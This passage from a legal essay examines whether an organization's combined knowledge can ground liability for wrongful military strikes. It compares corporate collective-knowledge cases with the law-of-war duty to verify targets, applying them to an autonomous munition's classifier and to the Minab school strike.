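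The two passages are in some tension. If leaders must build a system that catches wrong information, they cannot fully excuse themselves by saying the system gave them wrong information. They would also need to say they had good reason to think it worked. In Belgrade, that would have meant asking when somebody had last updated the list of embassies.

The excuse is weaker still when no other agency is involved. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) begins with the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in October 2015. General John Campbell, who commanded the American forces there, said that the aircrew had sent its headquarters the coordinates of the building about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the hospital's coordinates and access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the target's coordinates matched the hospital's. Although the headquarters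 had both pieces of information, the American military did not treat this as intent to attack a hospital. According to Kumar, its investigators found that some personnel had failed to follow the rules, but reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts.

### Adding up what a company's employees know

American corporate law can attribute knowledge to an organization more directly. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had not reported 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, although the law required it to. One customer had made them all, each time by giving a teller several checks, all for less than that amount. The trial judge told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, then "the bank knows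 them all".

The appeals court approved. It reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts, and should not escape responsibility just because their knowledge is divided too. This is the *collective knowledge* doctrine, which is close to what logicians call distributed knowledge.

But the bank's crime also had to be willful, and adding together facts known to different employees does not establish intent. The court looked for intent in the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, and there was evidence that some employees knew what they should have done. In 1997 the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the court had not really combined pieces of innocent knowledge into guilty knowledge.

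Later courts have mostly refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way. SAIC, a large government contractor, advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for releasing slightly radioactive material. It had promised that it had no conflicts of interest, but other parts of the company worked with businesses that stood to gain from the rules. The government sued under a law against knowingly making false claims for payment, and the trial judge allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the verdict on those claims. It held that a plaintiff cannot prove guilty knowledge by piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who may never have had contact with each other.

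This does not let companies benefit from keeping themselves ignorant, because the law in the SAIC case also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. In 2003 another appeals court, in a case against a Westinghouse company, refused to require that one employee know of both the misconduct and the false certificate. It warned that such a requirement would lead companies to set up separate offices whose staff sign certificates and know nothing else.

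That warning applies to weapons. Suppose the manufacturer's sales office certifies that the classifier meets its specification in all weather, while an engineer knows that it fails in dust. If the engineer also knows that this failure breaches the specification, the company should not escape liability just because the person who signed the certificate was unaware of it. The case is different if the engineer knows only that dust blurs outlines and someone else knows only what the specification says, because each is then innocently unaware that the classifier falls short.

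### The six facts under each rule

The corporate cases do not govern armies, but they show what it would mean to apply each idea of knowledge to the radar attack.

| Rule | Whose knowledge counts | Result for the radar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57, with the British declaration | The planners' and the commander's, including what they could reasonably have obtained | F1, F2, F3, F5 and F6 count. F4 counts if somebody could have asked the engineer in time |
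| "Had reason to know" | One commander's, including information received but not read | The danger counts only if some warning had reached the commander |
| *Bank of New England* | The total of what all employees know at work | The organization knows F1 to F6, and so arguably knows the danger |
| SAIC | Individuals', including any truth that they recklessly avoided | Nobody knows the danger, so the organization does not either |
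| The 2000 committee | Each person's own, with an excuse for wrong information from another agency | The operator and commander are probably excused |

The *Bank of New England* rule attributes the most knowledge to an organization, though it does the least to protect the drivers. It would let a court say that the organization knew its munition might dive at a truck, even if nobody in it could have acted on this. The result also depends on whether the engineer and the operator happen to have the same employer. If the engineer works for the manufacturer and the operator for the army, no single employer has both F4 and F5 to add together.

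The SAIC rule more accurately describes what people knew. But under it, an organization can benefit from keeping its engineers and operators apart, as long as nobody does this in order to stay ignorant. The provision on reckless disregard only partly solves this problem, because an organization that has never thought about dust has not consciously ignored it.

Article 57 deals better with this problem because the test is what people should have done to find out, rather than what they knew. A commander with three hours and a working telephone can ask whether the classifier has ever been tested in such weather. If a missile battery is already firing at friendly aircraft, there may be no time to ask, and the same ignorance is easier to excuse.

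### What was available before the Minab strike

Lawyers who wrote about the strike on the school in Minab agree that information about the school existed but draw different conclusions from this. Most of their analyses date from March and April 2026, before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

According to Just Security, the information was available, but the institutional process for bringing it to light failed. The Defense Intelligence Agency's label did not relieve targeting officers at Central Command, their lawyers or the commander of their shared duty to verify the building. But a lawyer relying on the old label could not have found the mistake, so adding legal reviewers would not have helped unless they had other information.

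Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* says that the United States "did not have readily available information" that the school was separate from the base, though public sources could show this. "Available" can mean easy to get for anyone who looks, or already in the record from which the planners worked. This information was available only in the first sense, which is the one that matters for Article 57, provided that looking was feasible.

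Völkerrechtsblog reports that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic argues military staff could presumably have identified the school from open sources, as journalists did. The comparison is slightly unfair because the journalists already knew which building to look at, while the staff had thousands of targets. But this was a fixed site, and the attack came on the first day of a war that the United States had prepared. Human Rights Watch quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describing "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning". Boothby also thinks the long build-up gave planners every opportunity to choose that day's targets with great care. On the reported facts, checking this building seems to have been feasible.

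Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* takes the same view, calling the apparent reliance on outdated intelligence a serious violation of the duty to verify. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) is more cautious about what the planners did, saying that watching the site might have shown children with backpacks but that it was not known whether anyone had done so.

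The American manual gives the planners their best defense. Kumar notes that, according to the manual, poor military judgment does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. Just Security explains that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. That standard protects a planner who had no reason to doubt the label, but a belief is harder to call reasonable if nobody looked at a current image.

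Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) argues that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In the Minab case, it finds the failure so obvious that it would be difficult to argue that the staff did not intend an unlawful attack or accept the risk of one. This goes too far, because a staff member who believed the label on the record would have behaved the same way, and that explanation fits the reported facts better than a wish to hit a school.

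The bypassed warnings matter more here than the old label. In March, Just Security described command responsibility as unlikely without evidence that commanders "were specifically warned of the misclassification". The reported warnings were less specific, but the Čelebići judges accepted general warnings. Human Rights Watch defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a prosecutor would also have to ask how likely the commanders thought it was that an old record described a school.

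Boothby's questions for the investigators are about how the information passed from one person to the next. Did the planners have any sign that the building was or might be a school? Which sources did nobody consider, and why? Did any doubts reach the people who decided?

In July, Senator Tim Kaine similarly asked the defense secretary what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, what happens to a target after somebody raises a concern, and why the school stayed on the list for years (Kaine, 2026).

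### A ground of liability but not of control

In the corporate cases, courts have used an organization's knowledge as a ground of liability, though a disputed one, to stop companies from profiting when they divide knowledge among their employees. No judge in these cases suggested that the bank had better control of its reporting because its employees together knew all the parts of the rule. If anything, their combined knowledge counted against the bank because the bank had failed to use it.

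The law of war barely uses the organization's knowledge even in this way. States are responsible for what their armed forces do, and *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that this remains true when they use autonomous weapons, because a commander has to authorize the use. A court can therefore hold a state responsible for an attack without combining what everyone in its army knew. Lawyers judge individuals by what each person knew or should have found out, and the 2000 committee even treated the division between agencies as a reason to excuse people.

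An army also cannot defend an attack by saying that it knew enough as a whole. If the engineer knew about dust and the operator saw it, the army will find it harder to show that the commander took feasible precautions, because the missing information was available. The closest the law comes to treating organizational knowledge as a basis for control is the duty to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information. An army meets that duty by getting the warning to someone who can stop the launch.
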